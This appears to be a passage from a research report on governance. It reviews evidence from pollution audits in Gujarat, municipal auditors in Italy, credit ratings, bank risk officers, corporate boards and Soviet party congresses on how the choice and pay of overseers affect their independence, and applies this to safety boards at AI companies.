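- In the second year only, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the engineers' own. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

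Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the ordinary system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
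| Auditors' readings of soot and dust just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of soot and dust just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some remained, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers found. About three factories in ten filed no audit in a given year, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the fall in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

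Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at factories where the new rules applied. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors, because the same firms that misreported for a paying client reported more honestly when the client had no power over them.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because a few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary system contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

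The worst polluters made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was only slightly over. Honest reports changed what factories did when the regulator was likely to act on them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reports to the executive who wants the launch, so its honest reports may change much less.

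### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central fund paid but factories still chose, factories could pick a lenient auditor. If a lottery chose the auditor but the fee was too low, the auditor couldn't afford to take samples. Without spot checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent numbers, or take a side payment, as the collusion models describe.

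The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Under the new system, reported pollution fell gradually during 2009, presumably because factories were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. There was no similar jump under the ordinary system. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus itself made reports more accurate.

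The researchers acknowledge that this part of the evidence is not experimental and that two other things changed at about the same time. They assigned auditors afresh for 2010, and the number of firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27. They also showed auditors how the accuracy formula scored their 2009 readings, which may have made the spot checks feel more real. The bonus probably helped, but its effect may be smaller than the jump suggests.

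Auditors already reported more honestly in 2009, before the bonus was introduced and when the researchers had announced no penalty for inaccuracy, so random assignment, central payment and spot checks were enough to change their behaviour. The checks may also have had an effect of their own. When engineers began checking factories under the ordinary system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at other factories in that system.

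Gujarat later adopted much of the scheme. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations that supported the trial, the regulator in 2012 approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, says that software assigns the auditors so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. Factories again pay for their own audits, but the fee is fixed and they do not choose the auditor. The state evidently thought these two rules made a central fund unnecessary.

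In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole country. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

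### Choosing auditors by lottery in Italy

A reform in Italy comes much closer to isolating the effect of appointment. Italian municipalities must have professional accountants audit their budgets. Until 2012 the municipal council chose them, which in practice meant the mayor chose them, because the mayor always has a council majority. A law of August 2011 introduced a lottery among qualified accountants instead. The national rules on auditors' pay, which leave mayors little discretion, stayed the same.

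Each municipality switched to the lottery when its auditor's three-year term ended, between late 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) studied 5,603 municipalities, comparing those that switched early with those that had not yet switched. After the lottery, budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. Municipalities achieved this by collecting over 20% more property tax, mostly from finding property that had escaped it, and did not cut spending.

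Before the reform, these auditors already served fixed terms, and a council could dismiss them only by proving that they had failed in their duties. But the mayor could reappoint them once, and 57% were in a second term. The lottery had a larger effect where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. Vannutelli treats this difference as suggestive, but it fits the view that a renewable term, such as SAG members have, gives weak protection.

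Personal ties seem to have mattered too. The share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the improvements were mainly in municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. In small municipalities, most of the effect came from accountants who were new to municipal work. Larger municipalities could draw only auditors with previous municipal experience, but these municipalities still improved. So in Italy, unlike in Gujarat, some of the gain came from having different auditors and some from changing the conditions they worked under.

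The study measures whether municipalities did what the national government wanted, which is only indirect evidence that auditors became more honest. But the Italian auditors are more like a safety board than the Gujarati ones, because they also advise, giving written opinions on planned decisions, and they work with the same officials for three years. The usual worry is that outsiders know too little for such a role, and a later summary of the study by Vannutelli reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise. The accountants new to municipal work had no ties to the mayor, but they had as much general accounting experience as the others.

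Large municipalities did not like the change. In December 2019 they negotiated back the power to choose the head of their audit committees.

### When borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

Credit ratings offer a test of whether it matters who pays an inspector. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower, or issuer, is to repay. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

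When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it could expect a high fee or where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade.

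A general improvement in the economy can't explain the rise, because Moody's rated the same bonds. Better access to information might explain part of it. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and pointed out that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more access to private information. Issuers are keener to share good news than bad, so this access could raise ratings without favouritism. But it doesn't readily explain why ratings rose mainly where the fees were high.

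Later comparisons suggest that who pays is only one of several influences. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three agencies that issuers pay with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while those of Fitch, which issuers also pay, were more lenient and no more accurate. Reputation may account for some of this. Three agencies do at least 95% of the corporate rating business, according to Penn State, and each would lose a great deal if investors stopped trusting it. Safety board members whose names and votes are secret have much less public reputation to protect.

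Investors have their own interests, so a rater they pay is not necessarily neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which participants who rated companies for a paying investor tended to favour ratings that suited that investor's position. This bias was smaller when the companies had more sophisticated investors. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, found that real investors demand higher interest when the rating an issuer paid for is more favourable than the one investors paid for. People outside an AI company usually cannot discount a safety committee's approval in this way, because they have no second opinion to compare it with.

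### Bias in private judgement

An inspector in Gujarat who invented a reading presumably knew it was false, but a safety board member is more likely to face an ambiguous question and answer it sincerely. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied whether working for one side changes what people privately believe.

In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with two playing the buyer and seller of a company and the other two playing their agents. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller put a value on the company, and the agents either endorsed the figure or suggested changes. Each agent then gave a private estimate to the experimenters. The instructions asked for an impartial figure, and agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million.

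On average, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than half the professors' figure, even though both groups of agents had read the same pages and had a reason to be accurate.

The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some depended on the client to give them more paid work afterwards, much as an employee depends on an employer for promotion. The method of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates, but with only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of side and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Payment did affect what agents told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for more work endorsed the client's figure unchanged, compared with about half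 of the others, and most of the changes suggested by those hoping for more work moved the figure further in the client's favour.

A third experiment kept the fee flat and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Agents' private estimates again favored their own side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, even though they had no money to gain from helping their clients. Acquaintance made no significant difference.

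Moore and colleagues think this happens because people who have argued for a high price remember the reasons for a high price more easily. When they later try to be neutral, they draw on a one-sided set of arguments without noticing. Good intentions don't help much, because people can correct only for a bias they know about. In the first of these two experiments, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. An agent who added back $0.13 million would have removed about 3% of the error.

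Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction", in which professionals do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In the collusion models, by contrast, the monitor knows the truth and takes a bribe to hide it. Rewarding monitors for reporting bad news can prevent this if the reward exceeds the bribe, but it can't make them report a danger they have convinced themselves doesn't exist.

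These laboratory results have limits. The agents had already taken a position in front of their clients, so some may have repeated it privately to be consistent. An extra $3 is a small reward, and nobody risked a career or a lawsuit. In another of the experiments, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five difficult accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors were given their role in only a sentence or two on a page. They were also on their guard, since the consent form mentioned bias and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction.

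### Measurable readings and contested judgements

The reforms in Gujarat relied on a quantity that a second person could measure, and parts of a safety board's work can be checked in the same way. Outsiders could rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests for hacking ability. If a model passed far more of them than the company had reported, the company would struggle to explain the discrepancy. These checks would protect a staff committee from bad test reports, even if its members stayed on the company's payroll.

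A decision that the remaining risk is acceptable cannot be checked in the same way. Two careful reviewers can read the same results and disagree, and when a disaster might happen once in a hundred launches, the outcomes will rarely show who was right. Paying members a bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer could make their judgements worse, because they would try to guess that reviewer's opinion. The laboratory studies are more relevant to this kind of judgement, and they give less reason to expect that changing pay alone would remove the bias.

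Random assignment would also be harder for an AI company to copy. The Italian lottery could draw on a profession of more than 150,000 accountants, most of whom had no connection with a given mayor. An AI company could choose its staff committee by lot from its qualified employees, so that an executive couldn't pick only people who never see a problem. But everyone in the draw would still have the same employer and probably own its shares. If an hour's distance from the mayor made a difference in Italy, colleagues who share an office with the launch team will struggle to be independent of it. However, outsiders who know enough to judge an advanced model are scarce, and many have worked for one of the companies or hope to.

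The conflict of interest is probably stronger inside a company than in any of these studies. An employee depends on a single employer, while an audit firm in Gujarat that lost one factory as a client could look for another. It is reasonable to expect at least some of the same distortion on a staff committee, though none of the studies can show how much.

One remedy would be to bar people who helped prepare a launch from voting on it, since they will have spent weeks arguing that the safeguards work. An easier one would be to have members write down their own view before they read the launch team's case, but the experiment with professional auditors gives this little support. Half of the auditors made their own valuation before judging the company's figure and half made it afterwards, and the order made no significant difference.

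## Statistical studies of directors, risk officers and workplace safety committees

Nobody has assigned directors to companies by lottery, the way Italy assigned auditors to municipalities, so researchers who study directors and risk officers have to compare companies that already differ and try to rule out other explanations. If a company with compliant directors pays its chief executive generously, the directors may be the cause, or the chief executive may be unusually able and have earned both the pay and the directors' trust.

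### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured co-option at about 1,500 listed American companies between 1996 and 2010. For each company and year, they calculated

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office / all directors.

A ten-member board with four directors who joined after the chief executive took office scores 0.4, and the average score was 0.47. The score depends only on when directors joined, but it is a reasonable sign of how many owe their seats to the chief executive, because chief executives usually influence the nominations and shareholders almost always elect the nominees.

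A board that monitors well should be more likely to dismiss the chief executive after a year of poor share returns. Coles and colleagues estimated how strongly boards responded, with more negative numbers indicating a stronger response. The estimate was −1.33 on boards with average co-option and −0.48 when co-option was one standard deviation higher, or about three more newcomers on a ten-member board. On a board made up entirely of newcomers, it was −0.09, or almost no response.

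The same rise of one standard deviation was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 more a year. This does not look like compensation for bearing more risk, since the chief executive's wealth was no more closely tied to the share price. Spending on buildings and equipment was 3% higher, but this link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between industries instead of between individual companies.

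When returns were average, chief executives with more co-opted boards were more likely to be counted as dismissed, which fits the theory less well. This measure is crude, because the researchers had to count any departure before age 60 as a dismissal. New directors also accumulate while a chief executive is in office, so co-option tends to be high when a long-serving chief executive leaves for any reason. The researchers adjusted for years in office, but perhaps not fully.

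In Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, a successful chief executive wins friendlier directors. This is the main threat to a causal reading, because a successful chief executive might also win higher pay and survive a bad year even if the directors were perfectly strict. Coles and colleagues tried to address this problem by using a 2002 rule change, when the two main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, all of whom counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. A reform meant to make boards more independent therefore raised co-option, for reasons that had little to do with how good the chief executive was.

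| Outcome | Link with higher co-option, all companies | Estimate using the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after poor returns | Response almost two-thirds weaker | Also weaker, but the evidence is marginal |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher | Higher, by a much larger amount |
| Tie between pay and share price | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | 3% higher | No clear effect |

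The result for pay holds up best in this test, but its size is hard to believe. It implies that going from no co-option to full co-option would more than double a chief executive's pay, whereas the main estimate is an increase of 22%. The researchers also had to assume that other reforms introduced at the same time affected both groups of companies equally. The direction of the effect on pay is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

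### Why the usual count of independent directors misses this

Studies of boards usually count the directors who neither work for the company nor have other ties to it. In this sample, these directors held 69% of the seats on average, and their share only weakly predicted dismissals or pay.

Across the sample, the share of independent directors stayed close to 69% however long the chief executive had served, while the share who predated the chief executive steadily fell. For example, suppose a new chief executive inherits a ten-member board with seven independent directors. Over the next eight years, five of the seven retire and new independent directors replace them. The board is still 70% independent by the usual count, but only two of its independent directors were there before the chief executive.

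On average, about half of the independent directors were co-opted. Boards with more independent directors who predated the chief executive appeared to respond more strongly to poor returns and to pay the chief executive less, while boards with more co-opted independent directors did the reverse. A director can meet every formal test of independence and still be lenient with a chief executive who helped choose them. The usual count of independent directors combines the two groups, so their effects largely cancel out.

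OpenAI's management appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for a year at a time, so the group would score 1 or close to it. Five directors are publicly known to have sat on the company's Safety and Security Committee since September 2024, and only Adam D'Angelo was on the board before Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023. Because the other four joined after that date, the committee would score 0.8 if counted from then. But one of those four, Paul Christiano, publicly criticised the company's approach to risk as he joined, so directors who arrive after the chief executive aren't always sympathetic to him.

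The measure works even less well for a company whose founder is still in charge. At Anthropic, it would count Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive, although an outside trust chose them. When it is public who chose each member, it makes more sense to use that information directly.

Some researchers see advantages in co-option. *The bright side of co-opted boards* also finds that pay and dismissal respond less to performance when more of the independent directors are co-opted, but it links such boards to more innovation. Its explanation is that managers take more chances on new ideas when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failure. This resembles the theory of friendly boards, and the added risk-taking may be good for shareholders. It is less reassuring on a safety board, because the executive might take more chances with other people's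 safety too.

### Outsiders who know too little

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied companies that the same wave of reforms had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened where it was hard to acquire.

Duchin and colleagues suggest that poorly informed directors can harm a company by pushing it in unprofitable directions. For example, a director voting on whether to close a chain of shops can check the sales figures for every branch, but that kind of information is missing when the vote is on cancelling a research project that only a few employees understand. The director may then cancel a good project or insist on a bad one, and has the power to enforce the mistake.

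Because the law forced these companies to change, the result is less open to the objection that companies add outsiders when they are already in trouble. But the companies that had to change had chosen to have few outsiders, and some may have had good reasons. Companies that are hard to understand may also differ in other ways that make outsiders less useful to them.

AI developers probably belong with the companies where outsiders have difficulty getting information. An outside member of a safety board may need weeks of help to judge whether a model's good behaviour in tests will last after its release, and the company holds most of the evidence. But the company and the board can change how difficult this is. METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, could learn things far more easily than a part-time director who relies on briefings. The finding is therefore as much a reason to give outsiders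 staff and access as a reason not to appoint them.

Filling a committee entirely with outsiders can make the problem worse. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* points out that independent directors may be more willing to question managers but have fewer chances to do so if they spend more of their time in committees that no manager attends. It reports that the evidence is inconclusive on whether the American reforms made boards more effective.

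Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied boards where most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored better but gave weaker strategic advice. They paid less excess compensation, dismissals followed performance more closely, and managers manipulated earnings less. Companies decide how to divide up committee work, so this comparison can't establish cause as well as a change in the law can. If heavier committee work does weaken advice, that matters less for a safety board, whose main job is to monitor, than for a full board that also has to plan the company's future.

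### Risk officers and bank losses

A bank's chief risk officer resembles a member of a staff committee more closely than a director does. The officer is an employee whose job is to restrain colleagues, who often earn more by taking risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index. Four were about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

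Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis. A score one standard deviation higher went with annual share returns about 42% higher than the average in 2007 and 2008, and with 11% lower "tail risk", the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days. Ellul and Yerramilli warned against relying on the size of these crisis estimates, because the estimates compare different banks at one moment. When they compared each bank with itself from 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher still went with 13% lower tail risk in the following year.

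The obvious objection is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and give risk officers more standing. Some of the study's own evidence supports this. Banks with the worst losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. If banks strengthened risk management when they learned they needed it, these banks should have strengthened it the most.

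To address this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. A bank's preference for caution should have little effect on what its peers did. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk, which supports a causal interpretation. But banks of similar size may also share other influences on their losses, such as regulatory attention or lines of business.

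The study also doesn't establish which part of the index matters. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's risk committee predicted tail risk on its own. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active risk committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. The study therefore doesn't show that a bank would benefit from raising the officer's salary alone.

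Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Keys and colleagues (2009) in which lenders that gave their risk managers a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer mortgage defaults. This finding does not fit the concern that high pay makes risk officers less independent because they have more to lose. Relative pay may matter mainly as a sign of rank. A risk officer who earns as much as the head of trading can argue with them as an equal, even if both depend on the chief executive. The index excludes shares and options from the officer's pay, so it provides little evidence about whether an officer with a large shareholding would be as strict.

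### When the law required risk committees

After the crisis, Congress made large banks adopt some of these arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the law to test whether these committees and officers make banks safer. Two of the researchers, Daniel and Naveen, had also worked on the study of co-option.

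The researchers followed banks that had to create a committee or appoint a risk officer, and compared them with banks that were subject to the same law but already complied. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold that had to create a committee with banks just below it that had no committee and weren't required to have one. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to repeat this second comparison for risk officers.

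Neither the committees nor the officers had a clear effect on risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) reports 120 versions of the analysis, using data from 2005 to 2018 and several measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, about what chance alone would produce, and significantly higher in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant difference.

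The 2019 version of the study reports that bank risk fell after the law passed. However, it did not fall more at banks that had to add committees and officers than at banks that already had them, so the decline alone does not show that the new committees reduced risk.

This result only partly conflicts with the study of the 72 banks. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk officer's standing, while the law required only that the post exist. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer, but even in 2009 fewer than half of those officers were among the five best-paid executives. A bank required to create a committee can fill it with agreeable people and ignore it. The years after 2010 were also fairly calm for American banks, so even an effective committee would have had few disasters to prevent.

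Alternatively, risk officers may never have made much difference, and cautious banks may simply have appointed stronger ones. This possibility deserves weight because the Dodd-Frank study has the better method for establishing cause. At the least, the experience of banks gives little support for a law requiring AI developers to have a safety board without rules on who sits on it and what it can do.

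It may also be wrong to expect a risk committee to lower risk. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average, but they argue that a committee can still be valuable. Banks make money by taking risks, and a good committee might help a bank take the amount it intends. Many large and complex banks had created one before the law required it. But if a safety board at an AI company is meant to protect people outside the company, it would be hard to call the board a success if it left the danger unchanged.

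### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Bank regulators and consultants often recommend that a risk officer report directly to the directors, so that the chief executive can't suppress bad news. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested this advice using American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks and knew who the risk officer reported to at 85 of the larger ones.

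Seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, the researchers found that returns were 24 percentage points higher in the first group than at banks in neither group, and 28 points lower in the second. If a comparable bank in neither group turned $100 invested into $74, the average for the 85, the estimates imply about $98 with a risk officer who reported to the board and $46 with one who reported to the chief executive.

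These differences are very large, but they come from only 13 banks. If one bank in a group of six collapsed because of its mortgage business rather than its reporting line, it could greatly change the group's average. Boards that cared about risk before the crisis may also have been the ones that wanted to hear from the risk officer directly. The researchers acknowledge that they had no good way to separate the effect of the reporting line from such unmeasured differences. The finding is consistent across their tests, but all of them use the same few banks.

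Seniority alone did not seem to help. Across the 372 banks, those with a risk officer on the executive board had about the same returns as those without. All six officers who reported to the chief executive had such a seat, which suggests that a seat does little to protect an officer in that position.

Among the 85 banks, those with a risk committee had lower returns, but returns were higher the more often the committee met. On the main estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one, and the average was about four. Meetings are easy to hold, so the banks that held many of them probably took risk more seriously than the others did. Still, an AI developer could publish an annual meeting count without revealing secrets, and outsiders could learn a little from it.

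### When independent directors want more risk

In their bank study, Aebi and colleagues also tested something very close to co-option. They found no link between the share of directors who had joined before the chief executive and returns in the crisis. They had this figure for only 55 banks, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. But banks with more independent directors did no better either, and in some comparisons they did worse. So did banks with more directors who had worked as executives in banking or insurance.

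Aebi and colleagues suggest that these boards pushed their banks to make money for shareholders by taking risks that looked sensible until the crisis. If so, the directors were doing their job as they understood it, and could have been willing to overrule a chief executive who was too cautious.

Independence from the executive and concern for safety are therefore separate qualities. Coles and colleagues measured whether directors held the chief executive to account for share returns, and a director who is strict about returns may be impatient with a two-month delay. OpenAI's agreements with two states address this by requiring its directors to set aside shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions. The people who choose a safety board's members also need to ask what those members care about, because they can't learn this from counting outsiders or checking when members joined.

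Selection, outside membership and reporting lines are hard to rank against each other because the outcomes differ. The evidence on selection is the strongest, because it comes from a large sample, partly holds up in a test based on a change in the law, and agrees with the Italian lottery results. The evidence on outside membership is also based on a change in the law, but it supports outsiders only where they can learn about the company easily. The case for a direct line to the board is plausible but has very little data behind it. The benefit of a direct line also depends on selection, since a risk officer gains less from reporting to directors who all owe their seats to the chief executive.

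### Who chooses the employees on a workplace safety committee

Workplace safety committees allow a more direct test of safety than share returns or executive pay, because researchers can count injuries. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, found that British manufacturing workplaces with a joint committee of managers and employees, where unions appointed all of the employee members, had significantly fewer injuries than those where managers alone decided on safety.

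Because one group had a union-appointed committee and the other had no committee, the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from letting unions choose the members. A better test would compare union-appointed committees with manager-appointed ones in factories with similar machinery.

Injury counts are also an imperfect measure of how well safety committees work. Dangerous factories have more reason to set up committees, and unionized workers may be more willing to report accidents. Both would make the committees look less effective than they are. But a well-run company may be both more willing to work with a union and better at preventing accidents, which would make the committees look more effective than they are.

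Employees at an AI company could elect some members of a staff committee in the same way, and a member who kept quiet might then lose the next election. But elected members, like members chosen by lot, would still depend on the company, and without a union nobody would be obliged to defend them.

The voters' interests would also differ. Factory workers who choose a safety representative are protecting themselves, because the machines can injure them. The people most at risk from a dangerous AI model are mostly outside the company and have no vote, while many employees own shares in the company. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. A committee elected by those employees might have been formally more independent of the chief executive but no more willing to oppose him.

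## Party congresses and union conventions filled with paid officials

Political parties and trade unions have long used elections to stop leaders from choosing who judges them. Local members elect delegates to a congress or convention, which elects the leaders. But the leaders often influence who gets paid posts in local branches, and the people in those posts often become delegates. The leaders can then end up choosing the body that elects and judges them.

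### The circular flow of power

The best-known example is the Soviet Communist Party in the 1920s. Its highest authority was the party congress, which elected a Central Committee to run the party between congresses. A smaller group, the Politburo, made the main political decisions, and the Secretariat handled personnel and records. In April 1922, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, a short notice in Pravda, announced to members that Joseph Stalin now headed the Secretariat.

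According to the usual account, Stalin used his post as General Secretary to influence who became party secretary in each region. The secretaries shaped their regions' delegations to the party congress. The delegates voted for Stalin and his allies, who in return kept the secretaries in their jobs. Robert Daniels, an American historian of Soviet politics, called this the "circular flow of power". Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, notes that historians generally take this account for granted, but argues that archival evidence has strengthened the case against it.

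Indirect elections make it easier for leaders to control the outcome. Suppose a party has 81 members in nine branches of nine. Each branch elects one delegate by majority, and the nine delegates elect the leader. The leader needs five delegates, and each of those needs five votes, so 25 supporters out of 81 are enough. If the party has k rounds of voting in groups of nine, the smallest share of members that can win is

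(5/9)^k,

or 31% for two rounds and 17% for three. The supporters have to be in the right branches, which is easier to arrange for an office that can transfer officials from one branch to another.

The winter of 1923–24 shows how delegate selection worked. A group around Leon Trotsky challenged the Politburo majority, led by Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, and demanded freer debate and more elections within the party. In *Trotsky Protests Bureaucratization*, Trotsky (1923) complained about "secretarial selection". Daniels (1997), in *Bürokratischer Fortschritt und gesellschaftlicher Rückstand in der Russischen Revolution*, quotes his claim in the same letter that even in the worst days of the civil war economy, the party had used appointment less than a tenth as much as it did when he wrote.

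The opposition was strongest in Moscow. Reznik reports in *The Left Opposition and the practices of parliamentarianism within the Bolshevik Party* that the leadership's supporters won the city's Zamoskvoretsky district by about 260 votes to 230. The district then sent 40 delegates to the Moscow provincial conference. According to Timofei Sapronov, an opposition leader, only three or four of them came from the opposition, so 47% of the votes produced at most 10% of the delegates. Another opposition leader, Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, predicted that a national conference of 600 would include only 50 or 60 opposition supporters, and the actual number was even lower.

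These figures come from the losing side, and a rule that gives the majority nearly every seat would explain much of the gap even if the Secretariat had not interfered. The opposition seems to have used the same rule when it could. Pravda accused Sapronov's supporters of shutting the minority out of the delegation from another district, Voskresensk.

Zinoviev came close to admitting that the leadership chose its own judges. He told a party conference in Petrograd that critics might object to the Central Committee picking delegates just before the congress that would criticise and re-elect it. He said that this was a mockery by the standards of abstract democracy, but that the revolution needed it.

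The leadership's control was far from complete. Of the 277 delegates in Moscow's Khamovniki district, party officials counted 141 for the leadership and 103 for the opposition, yet the opposition had a majority when the district conference met. Nikolai Bukharin, who supported the leadership, privately warned Zinoviev not to overestimate their victory. He wrote that the opposition had done well in Moscow even though the leadership controlled the party's whole organisation and its press.

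### Why regional secretaries supported Stalin

*The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017) reports very little archival evidence that Stalin filled regional posts with personal followers. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and the Secretariat could barely keep up. Its records describe it as assigning officials "completely blindly".

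Harris argues that the secretaries had their own reasons to side with Stalin. Feuds had paralysed many local branches, and people with basic administrative skills were scarce. Trotsky wanted members to elect every party committee and personnel departments to lose their power to assign officials. Provincial secretaries trying to rebuild a ruined economy saw these changes as likely to cause more chaos, and they could also have lost their jobs.

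This evidence weakens the idea that Stalin won loyalty through individual appointments, though favouritism does not always leave a written record. It gives much less support to the idea that the congress could check the leadership. Many delegates were officials whose careers depended on the appointment system that Trotsky wanted to abolish. They could vote to keep it without liking Stalin or receiving any instructions from him.

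A safety board could fail in the same way. An executive might choose members purely for their competence and still get a board that rarely objects, because every candidate has a salary and shares that depend on the company's success. The co-option measure used for company directors wouldn't detect this, since it is based on when people joined, not on what they stand to lose.

### The Central Control Commission

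The Soviet party also had a Control Commission, which resembled a safety board more closely than the congress did. In September 1920, the Ninth Party Conference called in *On the Regular Tasks of Party Construction* for an impartial commission of experienced members to work beside the Central Committee. The party congress would elect the commission, which could investigate complaints of every kind.

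In March 1921 the party adopted detailed rules for this commission and for similar ones in the regions, which appear in Marxists Internet Archive's *On the Control Commissions* (1921):

- Members could not sit on party committees or hold responsible administrative posts.
- Nobody could transfer members to other work before their terms ended.
- Members could attend any meeting of the committees they supervised and speak there, but had only an advisory vote.
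- Party committees had to carry out the commission's decisions and could not cancel them. Disputes went to a joint meeting and then, if necessary, to the congress or regional conference.
- Members of the central commission worked on it full time, and all the commissions had to publish reports in the press.

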